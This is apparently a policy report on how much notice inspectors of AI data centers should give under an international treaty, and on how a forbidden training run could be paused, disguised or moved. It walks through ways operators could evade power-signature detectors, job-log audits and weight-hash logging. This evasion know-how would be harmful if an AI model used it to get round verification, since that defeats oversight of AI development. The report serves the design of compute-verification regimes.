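| Operation | GPUs | Time | How often it would fit into 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving a checkpoint | 480 | 18–32 seconds | at least 5,400 times |
| Stopping and restarting on the same machines | 2,048–16,384 | 46–65 seconds | at least 2,600 times |
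| Stopping and restarting with all machines reassigned | 2,048–16,384 | 8–13 minutes | at least 220 times |
| Recovering from a failure, up to the first new step | 6,144 | 9.7 minutes (median) | about 300 times |
| Loading the checkpoint and data | 480 | 33 minutes (average) | 87 times |
| Recovering from a failure, up to nearly full speed | 6,144 | about an hour | 48 times |

An OCPF's 120 hours would allow two and a half times as many repetitions.

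Some restarts take hours or fail. In Lablup's study, automatic recovery succeeded in only 4 of 12 series of attempts, and the median downtime was 1.9 hours, or 3.3 hours when staff restarted the run by hand. Early in the same project, a data-loading fault made start-up take more than eight hours. During the Beam run, 19 restarts crashed again before the chips were back at full speed. Restarting after a planned pause should be more reliable, since the machines are working when the pause begins, but an operator could not count on resuming within an hour.

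A pause should not harm the model. After a deliberate restart, ByteDance sometimes repeats a few training steps and checks that the results match the earlier ones exactly. LongCat-Flash's developers could also repeat any step with identical results. A run paused for four days could therefore produce the same model as an uninterrupted run.

Reinforcement learning, a later phase in which the model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, needs more care because a pause interrupts many attempts midway. DeepSeek warns against restarting these attempts from scratch, because short answers are more likely to have finished before the interruption, and the model would learn to give shorter ones. Its system therefore saves each word fragment as the model produces it and resumes the attempts from the saved text. A developer without such a system could let the current attempts finish before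 pausing, and the notice period leaves ample time for that.

### Whether a pause fits into the notice period

Let *N* be the notice and *c* the time it takes to pause the run and clear the machines. The operator can finish in time if

*c* ≤ *N*.

Pausing a training run takes only minutes. On a large cluster, the operator might slow the chips down gradually, because Meta found that starting or stopping a whole run could change power use by tens of megawatts at once. Even a gradual slowdown would be unlikely to take more than an hour.

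Clearing the machines can take longer, depending on what the operator wants to keep. ByteDance stores copies of its checkpoints in the machines' memory and on their disks, as well as on neighbouring machines. In Lablup's study, use of shared storage grew by about 510 terabytes in 55 days, mostly from checkpoints. Moving that much data to another site would take about 11 hours over a 100-gigabit line. Over a 10-gigabit line it would take about 113 hours, which is longer than the notice period for a Schedule 2 site but just within the one for an OCPF.

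The operator needs only one checkpoint to resume, though, and could delete the rest. Sending one the size of Beam's over the slower line would take about 1.7 hours, so *c* is realistically between a few minutes and a few hours. The condition holds easily with 48 hours' notice, and it would still hold if the government took the full six hours that American law allows to pass on the notification. It would probably hold even with the 12 hours' notice of a challenge inspection. Shorter notice prevents a pause only if it leaves the operator less time than *c*.

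### What a pause costs in training time

Let *D* be the length of the inspection and *r* the time to restart. Each pause then costs about

*c* + *D* + *r*

hours of training. The notice *N* does not appear in this sum, because the operator can keep training until shortly before the inspectors arrive. Extending the notice from 48 to 120 hours would cost the operator nothing, whereas each extra day of inspection would cost a day of training.

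Suppose a data center receives two inspections a year, the most the OPCW allows at one plant site, and *c* and *r* are close to zero. Under the 96-hour limit for Schedule 2 inspections, the pauses would total 192 hours, or 2.2% of the year. Under the 24-hour limit for OCPF inspections, they would total 48 hours, or 0.5%.

| Assumption, with two inspections a year | Schedule 2 terms | OCPF terms |
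|---|---|---|
| *c* and *r* close to zero | 192 hours (2.2%) | 48 hours (0.5%) |
| *c* and *r* one hour each | 196 hours (2.2%) | 52 hours (0.6%) |
| The same, plus 3 hours of briefing and 24 hours of report-writing per inspection | 250 hours (2.9%) | 106 hours (1.2%) |

The third row applies if the operator keeps the run paused until the inspectors leave for good. Under OCPF terms, the longer pause more than doubles the cost, because the briefing and the report together can take longer than the inspection.

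These losses are small compared with what developers already accept. Even at its best figure of 97%, ByteDance lost 3% of its training time to interruptions, more than in any row of the table. Reflection lost 23% of its 21.9 days. An operator could also use a pause for maintenance or software changes that would otherwise stop the run at another time. ByteDance already holds back less urgent code changes for up to 24 hours to make them during the next failure.

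Two inspections a year is also a high estimate. If about 3% of data centers were inspected each year, the rate for OCPFs in 2024, each site would lose an average of less than an hour of training a year. At the Schedule 2 rate of 18%, the average loss would be about 17 hours.

The inspectors' working hours can increase or reduce the training time lost. If they keep to the site's working day, a 24-hour inspection can stretch from Monday morning to Wednesday afternoon, and a continuous pause would last about 56 hours. An operator who can restart in an hour could instead train through both nights and lose only about 27 hours in total. This would be risky, since the inspectors might decide to work at night.

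The operator may be able to keep the run going if some of its chips are at other sites. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several data centers, and its system can drop a group of failed chips and continue with the rest after losing only tens of seconds. If a quarter of a run's chips were at the inspected site, a similar system could keep the other three quarters running, and a 96-hour pause at that site would lose as much computing as a 24-hour pause of the whole run. The system would have to cope with losing a whole site, which is a larger loss than the local failures Google describes.

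Another option is to move the whole run to a second cluster. *ByteCheckpoint* (2024), which describes ByteDance's system for saving and loading checkpoints, explains how a run can resume with its state divided differently among the chips, so the second cluster doesn't have to match the first. But it would need enough free capacity, which few companies are likely to have for their largest runs.

### What a pause costs in money

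A 96-hour pause on 100,000 chips loses 9.6 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental rate of $2 per chip-hour, the pause would cost $19.2 million, and each additional dollar in the rate would add $9.6 million. A 24-hour pause at $2 would cost $4.8 million.

Developers seldom publish the cost of their largest runs, but the same assumed rate of $2 per chip-hour gives a rough comparison. At that rate, using 100,000 chips for three months, the length of ByteDance's run, would cost about $432 million. The 96-hour pause would add 4.4%. That percentage is the same at any rental rate, but it is higher for shorter runs. The same pause would add about 13% to a 30-day run like LongCat-Flash's and 18% to one as short as Beam's main phase.

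The chips' rental price is closer to an upper limit on the loss than to the likely loss. An operator who rents the chips still pays for them during a pause, and one who owns them still bears most of their purchase cost. But either can recover part of the loss by using the chips to run finished models for paying customers in the meantime.

### Costs that are harder to price

Idle staff add little to the cost of a pause. Reflection had two people on call at any time during its long runs, and even a much larger team would cost far less over four days than the chips. The researchers could also work on other projects while they waited.

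Falling behind competitors could matter more. If two companies are racing to release similar models, the one that finishes four days later may lose customers or attention, and it cannot easily make up the time. The loss could be much larger than the $19.2 million for the chips, or close to zero if the company still has weeks of testing to do before release. Inspections would also delay competitors under the same agreement, although perhaps not at an equally bad moment.

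A pause could also raise suspicion, because an idle cluster would look stranger than an idle production line. Leaving 100,000 chips idle would waste $200,000 an hour at the assumed rate of $2 per chip-hour, and inspectors would want to know why the cluster stopped just before they arrived. The operator could plausibly blame a power failure, since power failures shut down Reflection's entire fleet several times, but the same explanation would be much less convincing at the next inspection. An operator with something to hide would therefore have good reason to keep the chips busy with lawful work.

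## Whether a training run could be disguised, and which records would show it

An operator who learns that inspectors are coming could stop a forbidden training run and leave the machines idle, switch the machines to permitted work, or move the run to another site.

### Idle machines, permitted work or a second site

Inspectors who found idle machines would ask why, but they could hardly check the answers. Once a chip's memory has been cleared, it holds no trace of what the chip ran the week before.

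Switching to permitted work before the visit is a better cover for a training run, because staff can show inspectors real jobs. If the site has always declared only inference, nothing on the day of the visit would contradict the declaration. The switch is the weak point, because the site would need new customers to explain a jump in inference just after the notification.

An operator could continue the run at a second site, but would have to move the saved state out of the building over the network or on storage devices. If the second site is secret, inspectors first have to find it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory onwards rather than searching for hidden buildings, because the supply chain for AI chips is narrow.

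### What would outlast the notice period

Computing leaves no residue like the chemical traces that can remain in a plant for months. New data overwrite the old in a chip's memory, the heat disperses, and power fluctuations are lost unless a meter records them. Inspectors therefore depend on records that began before the notification and that the operator cannot change undetected. The table gives rough judgements for each kind of evidence, including some that data centers do not yet produce.

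| Evidence | Who holds it | Could the operator alter it in 48 or 120 hours? | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's electricity and cooling records | Operator | Yes, in 48 | Heavy use of chips |
| Load data from the grid | Electricity company or grid operator | No | Heavy use; training only if the readings are very frequent |
| Network traffic volumes | Operator; telecoms companies for outside links | Its own records, in 48; the others, no | Large transfers, but not their content |
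| Job and storage logs | Operator | Single logs in 48; a consistent set perhaps in 120 | Training, if genuine |
| Ordinary chip counters | Operator | Yes, in 48 | Usually training, if genuine |
| Logs that the chip signs | Chip, or a server the inspectors trust | Only by breaking the chip's security | Training, depending on what the chip logs |
| Saved model weights | Operator | It could delete them in 48, but hardly forge a full history in 120 | Training |
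| Cameras and seals | Inspectors | Not without visible damage | Movement of equipment |
| Staff testimony | Employees | It could coach them in 48, and better in 120 | Training, if they are truthful |

### Electricity, cooling and the grid

The electricity company's meter is a better source than the operator's own power and cooling logs, because the operator can edit its own files but cannot rewrite another company's data. The meter readings could confirm whether the machines were idle during a period that the operator calls maintenance. They might also reveal a sharp change in use after the notification. Cooling records add little to the power records, because nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat.

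Total electricity use is a poor guide to the amount of computing, though. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much undeclared work an operator could hide behind a given total, even if the meter were perfect. Let *h* be the share of the machines' capacity that the declared work takes up. Let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be the highest and lowest energy that one declared operation might plausibly need, and *r*₃ the lowest energy for a hidden operation. As a fraction of capacity, the hidden work can then reach

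*h* × (*r*₁ − *r*₂) / *r*₃,

plus a smaller amount for uncertainty about cooling, idle power and other overhead. It must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. The gap between *r*₁ and *r*₂ is wide because the energy per operation depends on the voltage, the number format and even the numbers themselves, all of which the operator controls.

On Nvidia's A100 chips, an auditor using the electricity total could not, in the worst case, rule out hidden work of up to 1.16 times the machines' full capacity in their declared number format. The limit can exceed full capacity because hidden work can use a faster format. A schedule designed to match the expected energy use hid at least 0.41 times that capacity. If the auditor could also re-run the declared work under known conditions, the limit fell to as little as 0.059 times capacity.

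More frequent power readings reveal more about training because the chips' power use rises and falls about once a second, as they compute and then exchange results in each step. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, calculate that a meter needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second, to detect this pattern. Electricity companies typically bill large customers on averages over 15 minutes or longer, at least 1,800 times too long. Grid operators study these swings as an engineering problem, and some may keep faster recordings. The data center would not be able to alter those recordings, but inspectors could not count on them existing for a particular site.

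### Job logs and a balance of chip-hours

The scheduler that assigns jobs to chips records which program ran where and when, and the storage system records each checkpoint. If these logs are genuine, they would show training more clearly than a power meter. But the operator holds them, and a program can rewrite months of entries in an hour. Making the job logs agree with storage use, repair records, staff messages and the electricity company's readings is harder, and an operator attempting it would find 120 hours' notice much more useful than 48.

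Inspectors could use the logs to draw up a counterpart to the chemical material balance, which Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting:

chips × hours = declared work + idle time + repairs

A site with 10,000 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. If inspectors can confirm how the operator used 20 million of them, a hidden run could have used at most the remaining 1.6 million, which is enough to run the whole site for 160 hours. To confirm a declared job, inspectors would re-run part of it on computers that both sides trust.

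Inspectors have fewer outside records to check this balance against than they do for the chemical one. A chemical company's suppliers and customers hold matching invoices, whereas a developer training its own model may buy little for the run except electricity and deliver nothing until the model is finished. Inference is easier to verify because outside customers know what requests they sent. An operator could therefore find it easier to pass off training as internal research than as a service to customers.

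### Network traffic

Network records matter most if the operator moves the run. A checkpoint the size of Beam's is 7.7 terabytes, and a telecoms company may have a record of the volume transferred. But a busy inference service also sends a lot of data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) puts the packaging around each word fragment in a streamed answer at about 200 bytes. At that rate, the packaging for some 38 billion fragments would be as large as the checkpoint, and a large service could send that many in the normal course of business.

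Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that would let inspectors check the content of the traffic later. It would sit on every cable between the data center and the outside world and compute a hash of all the traffic. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single bit of the data. The inspectors would receive only the hashes, and the operator would have to keep the underlying data. Inspectors could later pick hashes at random and have a secure facility check the matching data. If the operator had misreported 0.1% of the records, 3,200 such checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

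After a notification, the operator could delete the data but could not replace them without breaking the match. The device would make it hard to get the results of hidden training out, but it would not detect the training directly, and someone would still have to watch for people carrying out storage devices. It is only a design so far, although Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration model would cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months.

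Scher and Thiergart consider a physical limit on the connections between chips especially promising. Inspectors would divide the site into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group but only slow ones to the outside. The slow links could carry the text that inference produces but not the much larger updates that chips exchange in a big training run. An operator would have to rewire the site to train across groups, and cameras could record the rewiring, so the length of the notice would matter little.

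### Telling training from inference by power use

Four studies from 2026 tested whether measurements can distinguish training from inference, including when the operator tries to disguise the training. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took readings once a second from nine counters built into Nvidia's chips, for measures such as power, temperature and memory use. They trained a classifier on labelled runs, then alternated for five rounds between inventing new disguises and improving the classifier.

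These counters need protection because the operator's own software reads them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that an operator could invent the readings or replay old ones from permitted work. They instead clamped a probe around the power cable of a single H200 chip. Training and inference differ partly because the chip updates the model's parameters at the end of a training step, which never happens during inference.

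Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of probe but gave the detector examples of only the declared work and none of training. The detector raised an alarm at anything else. The fourth study, a simulation by Kimpson, Baker and Graham, looks for the once-a-second rhythm at the level of a whole data center.

| Study | Measurements | Training without disguise | Disguised training |
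|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Chip counters, 1,404 runs on nine GPU models | 98.2% accuracy over all runs | 43–87% on the hardest unfamiliar cases |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current of one chip, 1,610 recordings of five seconds | 97% accuracy on unfamiliar models | At least 99% for three disguises; 48–88% for a fourth, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson | Current of one chip, 23.4 hours | Nearly all five-second windows detected | At least 99.9% of windows; all 188 short episodes within declared inference |
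| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power of a whole site | At least 96% of five-minute windows detected | As few as 27% of windows, but at least 87% of runs over a day |

Disguise also slowed training by 28% to 69% in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests. In the simulation, the only disguise that worked would require 93% to 267% more computing to train an equally good model, judging by small training runs. With notice, however, an operator could pause the run instead of disguising it, and a probe that inspectors attached on arrival would measure only permitted work. These methods detect past training only if the instruments were running before the notification.

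The results are encouraging, but two of the studies used only one chip, and the simulation used no measurements from an actual data center. A battery large enough to smooth the site's power use would also erase the rhythm. Kimpson's detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. That is tolerable for one chip, but at the same rate 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to combine readings or monitor only a sample.

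The reference recordings are another weak point, because the operator runs the chips while inspectors record permitted work, and could mix in some training. Kimpson added 90 seconds of training, in 18 five-second windows, to the 340 windows that set the alarm threshold. The detector then missed one type of hidden training completely, and it raised no extra false alarms that could have warned the inspectors.

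The distinction between training and inference may also become less useful over time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the two may become harder to tell apart as they converge technically, and that developers increasingly improve results by using more computing for inference.

### Logging model weights at random moments

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a record that would already exist when the notification arrives. During training, each chip holds some of the model's parameters, or weights. At random moments, the chip's built-in software would briefly pause training and copy these weights to the operator's storage. It would also compute their hash and either keep it in protected memory on the chip or send it to a server that the inspectors trust. The timing must be random, because otherwise the operator could swap in harmless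 weights just before each copy.

Inspectors would later choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes. For each hash, the operator would have to produce the matching weights, along with the settings, training data and intermediate checkpoints from the run that created them. An operator who had deleted the weights could not do this, and Shavit would treat a refusal to cooperate as evidence of guilt.

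Suppose a run lasts *T* days and uses a share *q* of the operator's chips, and each chip logs its weights *f* times a day on average. In the simplest case of Shavit's formula, inspectors who want to find at least one logged copy with probability *p* must examine

*s* = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *q*(1 − e^(−*fT*)))

chips. With one copy every ten days, a 30-day run and a probability of 90%, they need 24 chips if the run used a tenth of the stock, and 242 if it used a hundredth. The size of the stock makes no difference as long as the share stays the same. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could check 10 million chips worldwide for runs of 10²⁵ operations. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

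Pausing the run after the notification would do almost nothing to hide it from this system. A 90-day run would leave about nine hashes on each chip, and stopping two days early would prevent one more hash on only one chip in five. To hide the run, the operator would have to break into the protected memory or get rid of the chips, whose serial numbers the inspectors already have. Shavit accepts that a determined state could defeat the chip's protections, but expects most such attacks to leave physical damage.

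Several problems remain. The chip's software has to know which part of the memory holds the weights. The same chips run climate models and other non-AI programs, and Shavit found no simple way to tell these jobs from AI jobs. Many older chips lack the necessary security features. Until someone solves these problems, some chips would have to be exempt, and an operator could use those for a forbidden run.

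### Checking the history of a training run

The hashes are useful only if inspectors can tell a true training history from an invented one. Re-running the whole training would show which it is, but would take as much computation as the original run. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) presents tests that need less.

The developer first computes hashes of the training data and combines them into a single number, called a seed. The seed determines both the model's starting weights and the order in which it receives the data. Changing one bit of the data produces a completely different order, so the developer cannot easily swap in another dataset afterwards. The developer saves checkpoints during the run and later gives the inspectors the data, the code and the checkpoints.

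Inspectors then use the fact that a model temporarily remembers what it has just learned. For a piece of data *d* and a checkpoint *W*, they calculate

*M*(*d*, *W*) = average error on unseen data − error on *d*.

*M* should rise sharply at the first checkpoint after the model trained on *d*. If it does not, the developer probably invented the checkpoint or left the data out. When something looks suspicious, inspectors retrain the model from one checkpoint to the next and compare the results.

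The three researchers tried this on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, and on published checkpoints of other small models. The tests detected a history that joined two different runs, checkpoints that were averages of others, and missing data. The memory test did not detect undeclared extra data, because inspectors cannot test data they do not have, but retraining the affected part of the run revealed it.

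Testing 1% of the data takes about 1.3% of the computing used in the original run, not counting any retraining. For a 90-day run, that is about 28 hours on the same cluster. This is longer than a 24-hour inspection, so inspectors would probably have to finish the check elsewhere after the visit.

Neither 48 nor 120 hours would be enough to forge such a history by training a cover model of the same size. A forgery that takes less computing may be possible, because Choi and colleagues do not claim to have proved their tests secure. The tests can miss a modest amount of extra data in a few parts of the run. They do not apply to reinforcement learning, where the data do not exist in advance. A developer would also not volunteer the history of a secret run, so inspectors also need the hashes from the chips.

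Progress since 2023 has mostly been in designs and laboratory tests. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that would sign their own activity measurements with a secret key, so that inspectors could detect forgeries. But Kimpson and colleagues, in their study of electricity totals, report that the tamper-resistant readout and trustworthy monitoring software for such a system do not exist yet. They also note that proofs of training still depend on the operator's cooperation.

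### Cameras, seals and staff

Cameras and seals belong to the inspectors, so the operator could not alter them without leaving signs. They would show whether someone removed chips, brought in storage devices or changed the cables, but not what the chips computed or whether the operator moved a run off site over the network.

Staff can tell inspectors things that cameras can't record. A large training run needs engineers to deal with interruptions, and some of them will remember what they were working on. Two days' notice is enough time for staff to agree on a story or for the operator to send someone on leave, and five days also leaves time to rehearse. Inspectors could still interview employees separately and compare their accounts with repair records.

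Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, count interviews and whistleblower programmes among the simplest methods to introduce. They consider it unclear how well these methods would work, because that depends on how loyal the accomplices are and how well they lie. Scher and Thiergart are more confident that both would work. The more doubtful view seems safer for a state-backed project, where only a few trusted people may know the purpose of the run and speaking out could be dangerous.

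### How much of this is ready

Baker and colleagues reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts. They describe six largely separate layers of checks: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They think each layer could eventually provide meaningful evidence on its own, but they expect that operators could get around the first three until researchers make substantial progress. Many of the devices have yet to be built or thoroughly tested.

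Scher and Thiergart likewise conclude that most methods need years of development. They thought it would be difficult to identify training from power use if a state tried to hide it, but the 2026 experiments give some reason to be more optimistic. They expect engineers could design and test one kind of secure monitoring processor in less than two years and add it to existing chips.

In the meantime, they suggest, physical access can often replace missing technology. This works well for counting chips, even with five days' notice, because an operator would struggle to remove thousands of them unseen. A visit is much less useful for checking past training unless inspectors had already installed equipment, such as a power meter or a device on the network cables.

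## Choosing a notice rule for AI data centers

An operator can pause a training run within minutes, so a notice period of hours or days will not prevent a pause. The notice rule still matters because it determines how much the operator can delete, move or rehearse before the inspectors enter. A treaty can also require that records be held outside the operator's control before the notification arrives. A drafter has five main options and could combine them.

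| Rule | Main argument for it | Main argument against it |
|---|---|---|
| 48 or 120 hours' notice, with permanent monitoring | Ordinary travel is fast enough, and companies have time to protect secrets | The visit reveals little if the monitoring fails |
| Access within 2 to 24 hours | The operator has less time to move data and coach staff | It can still pause the run |
| Unannounced visits | Inspectors may find a run in progress | They have to come often and need a legal right to enter |
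| Inspectors always on site | The operator has no date to prepare for | High cost and a greater risk of spying |
| Notice with a duty to preserve evidence | It costs little, and deleting evidence becomes a breach in itself | Someone has to be able to prove the deletion |

### How much notice nuclear inspectors give

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) varies its notice with the risk. Under its standard agreement with states without nuclear weapons, it must announce a routine inspection 24 hours ahead at plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week ahead at most others. It may also make some routine inspections without notice, choosing them at random. Where practical, it tells the state roughly when to expect both kinds of inspection.

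Under an Additional Protocol, which states can add to their IAEA safeguards agreements, inspectors can look for undeclared nuclear material and activities. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2024), they must give at least 24 hours' notice in most cases, but at least two hours' notice if they are already at a site for a routine inspection or a design check and ask to see another place there. The IAEA may give even less notice "in exceptional circumstances", according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*.

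According to a fact sheet from the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2020), the two-hour rule applies when the IAEA is already on the site, so inspectors don't have to catch a flight or pass through customs. A treaty that promised two-hour access to data centers would therefore need inspectors who were already there for another reason or who lived nearby.

Enrichment plants have a stricter arrangement, because an operator could rearrange the centrifuges to make weapons-grade uranium between scheduled visits. In 1983 the countries developing the technology agreed with the IAEA that inspectors could make a limited number of unannounced visits to the centrifuge halls each year and enter within two hours of asking. The limits on these visits helped protect the centrifuges' design.

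In both centrifuge halls and data centers, the same machines can do permitted or forbidden work. Rearranging centrifuges takes days or weeks, so two hours' notice is short enough for inspectors to catch it. But stopping a training run can take about a minute, so inspectors would have to reach the machines almost instantly to have the same margin.

### Long notice with permanent monitoring

If instruments record what the chips do all year, inspectors don't need surprise visits. They can announce a visit days ahead and use it to check the instruments. The IAEA already relies heavily on such equipment at nuclear facilities, where it has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals.

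*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a light form of inspection for data centers. Auditors would receive anonymised reports on how the largest sites use their chips. They could also send mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared run. Inspectors would visit only the largest clusters, and might just check some randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with the monitoring.

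Such a visit depends on surprise about which chips the inspectors will pick, and the date can be public. If someone has tampered with a share *q* of the chips, inspectors who examine *s* of them find at least one with probability

1 − (1 − *q*)^*s*.

If an operator had altered 1,000 of the 100,000 chips at a site, inspectors would need to examine 230 chips at random for a 90% chance of finding at least one altered chip. If it had altered 10,000, they would need to examine only 22. This assumes that the tampering is still visible when inspectors arrive. A broken seal would still be broken after 120 hours, but an operator might be able to restore altered software in that time, so the monitoring system would also have to record software changes in a log that the operator could not edit.

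The main difficulty is that much of the equipment does not exist. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the devices a treaty would need most, such as on-chip meters that count operations, are also the least mature. It cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to deploy widely. Cloud companies could provide some data sooner, because they already record chip-hours, power and network use for billing, but those records do not cover developers that train on their own machines.

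Without working monitors, long notice is weakest against short training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would require states to declare any training run above 10²² operations. A run of that size takes 7.3 days on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. If notice came at a random moment during an undeclared run of that length, the operator could keep training and finish before the inspectors arrived in about 68% of cases with 120 hours' notice, and in about 27% with 48 hours' notice.

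### Access within hours

Shorter notice limits what the operator can do besides pausing. The table uses a checkpoint the size of Beam's (7.7 terabytes) and the data transfer rates from the earlier calculation.

| Time before inspectors enter | Pause the run | Send one checkpoint away over a 10-gigabit line | Most data it could send over a 100-gigabit line | Prepare staff for interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
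| 120 hours | Yes | Yes | 5,400 terabytes | Yes, with rehearsals |
| 24 hours | Yes | Yes | 1,080 terabytes | Briefly |
| 2 hours | Yes | Yes, with 17 minutes to spare | 90 terabytes | Hardly |
| 10 minutes | Probably | No | 7.5 terabytes | No |

Cutting the notice from 120 hours to 24 would therefore achieve little against an operator with a fast connection. With only two hours' notice, the operator would have to choose what to save and delete the rest, and would be more likely to make mistakes. But deleting data is faster than sending it elsewhere, so even two hours might be enough to remove the most obvious evidence.

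Travel limits how short the notice can be, since under the CWC the reception at the point of entry and the journey to the site can take up to 12 hours after landing. Inspectors also need valid visas before the notification goes out, because no consulate could be relied on to issue them within a day. NNSA lists one-year, multiple-entry visas among a state's duties under the Additional Protocol, while the CWC requires visas valid for two years.

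An inspectorate could avoid most of the delay by opening offices near the largest clusters. Most of the most advanced AI is developed in the United States and China, which would limit the number of offices needed and therefore the cost. Inspectors living two hours' drive from a site could arrive two hours after the notification, or send it from the gate.

Scher and colleagues ask for less than this. Their draft suggests that states keep every monitored site within 12 hours of an airport with scheduled international flights. For a suspected site, the state must give access within 24 hours of the decision to inspect. A country may receive up to 20 such challenge inspections a year. Both the inspected state and the state that requested the inspection must approve the inspectors.

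The decision to inspect could itself give a country advance warning, because it needs the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. If China asked to inspect an American site, the American government would learn of the suspicion during the Council's discussion, before the 24 hours began, and could apparently block the inspection. Under the CWC, by contrast, any single member state can request a challenge inspection. A drafter who copied the 24-hour limit would also need to change the voting rule, or the limit would mainly bind countries outside the Council.

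Others regard short notice as a distant goal. Miles Brundage and co-authors, in a proposal for auditing AI companies, include short-notice inspections in their highest level of audit, which they do not yet consider feasible. Belfield treats IAEA-style inspections as a long-term aim, noting that the IAEA did not settle its standard agreement until the early 1970s, thirteen years after its founding.

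### Watching the exits until inspectors can enter

A treaty can also limit what leaves the site while inspectors wait to get in, as the CWC does in challenge inspections. The times below are counted from the notification and are the latest that the OPCW's treaty text allows if the state receives the minimum 12 hours' notice.

| Event | Undeclared site | Declared Schedule 2 site |
|---|---|---|
| The inspectors land | hour 12 | hour 12 |
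| The state starts recording vehicles that leave | hour 24 | hour 24 |
| The inspectors reach the perimeter and take over the recording | hour 48 | hour 36 |
| The inspectors enter | hour 120 | hour 39 |

An undeclared site can keep inspectors out longer because the two sides may spend up to 72 hours at the site negotiating its boundary. The inspectors might then get in no sooner than they would at an OCPF with the ordinary 120 hours' notice, but traffic would have been recorded for the last 96 of those hours.

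The state must monitor every exit for land, air and water vehicles. It can keep traffic logs, take photographs or video, use chemical sensors supplied by the inspectors, or let some of the inspectors do the recording. Once the whole team arrives, the inspectors work from a strip up to 50 metres wide around the perimeter and may search departing vehicles. If the state withholds full access to a vehicle, it must make every reasonable effort to show that the vehicle is unrelated to the suspected breach. Inspectors may not search people or private passenger cars leaving the site, and the checks must not unreasonably hamper the plant's normal work.

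These rules suit drums of chemicals, which are hard to remove without a truck. At a data center, an employee could walk past the inspectors with a complete checkpoint on a drive in a coat pocket. To prevent this, Scher and colleagues let officials inspect any person or vehicle that leaves during the 24 hours before access, and allow surveillance of the site from the start of that period.

Neither text deals with network cables, the fastest way to move data out of a site. A rule for data centers could require the state to have telecoms companies record the volume of outgoing traffic from the moment of notification. The companies could start within minutes, before any inspector began traveling. The record would show a sudden large transfer but not its content, so it would work best at sites that normally send little data. At a site with a busy inference service, inspectors would need something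 like the hashing device that Cankaya and colleagues propose.

### How often unannounced visits would have to happen

Suppose that a forbidden run occupies a site for a share *u* of the year, and that inspectors always recognise training if they arrive while it is running. With *v* visits on random days, they catch it with probability

1 − (1 − *u*)^*v*.

| Length of the run | One visit a year | Visits needed for a 90% chance |
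|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 25% | 9 |
| 7.3 days | 2% | 114 |

If a data center were as likely to be inspected as an OCPF was in 2024, at 3% a year, unannounced inspections would catch a 90-day run less than 1% of the time. At the Schedule 2 rate of 18%, they would catch it about 4% of the time. Unannounced inspections therefore help little unless they are frequent, and frequent visits to many sites cost nearly as much as keeping inspectors there. Catching week-long runs this way would be impractical, since inspectors would have to visit about every three days.

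The estimate also favors the inspectors by assuming that nobody stops the run while they are at reception. An operator could give the guard a button to save and stop the run when inspectors arrive. If the treaty also copied the CWC's opening briefing, the operator would have up to three more hours. For unannounced visits to work, the treaty would have to let inspectors go to the machines after only a short safety talk at the door and hear the briefing later.

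Even so, an operator who stops a run when inspectors arrive has no time to invent a reason for it. Thousands of chips would go idle or change jobs just as the inspectors signed in, and the electricity company's readings might show the drop in power. If this happened twice, chance would no longer be a convincing explanation. Unannounced visits may therefore be more useful for provoking these suspiciously timed drops than for finding a run in progress, provided that someone other than the operator records the site's power use.

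### Inspectors who stay on the site

Scher and colleagues avoid the problem of notice at declared sites by requiring "continuous on-site verification" wherever there are more than 16 H100s or their equivalent. The methods may include in-person inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, mechanisms in the chips, and re-running declared work. If the treaty's technical body decides that these methods can't give enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off, and inspectors then check that they stay off.

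Training runs above 10²⁴ operations are forbidden. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and either side can refuse. The inspectors know which runs the site may carry out and can monitor them throughout, so they do not have to detect whether an operator has secretly paused a run. To hide another run at the same site, the operator would have to evade the instruments every day and could not simply wait for a visit to end.

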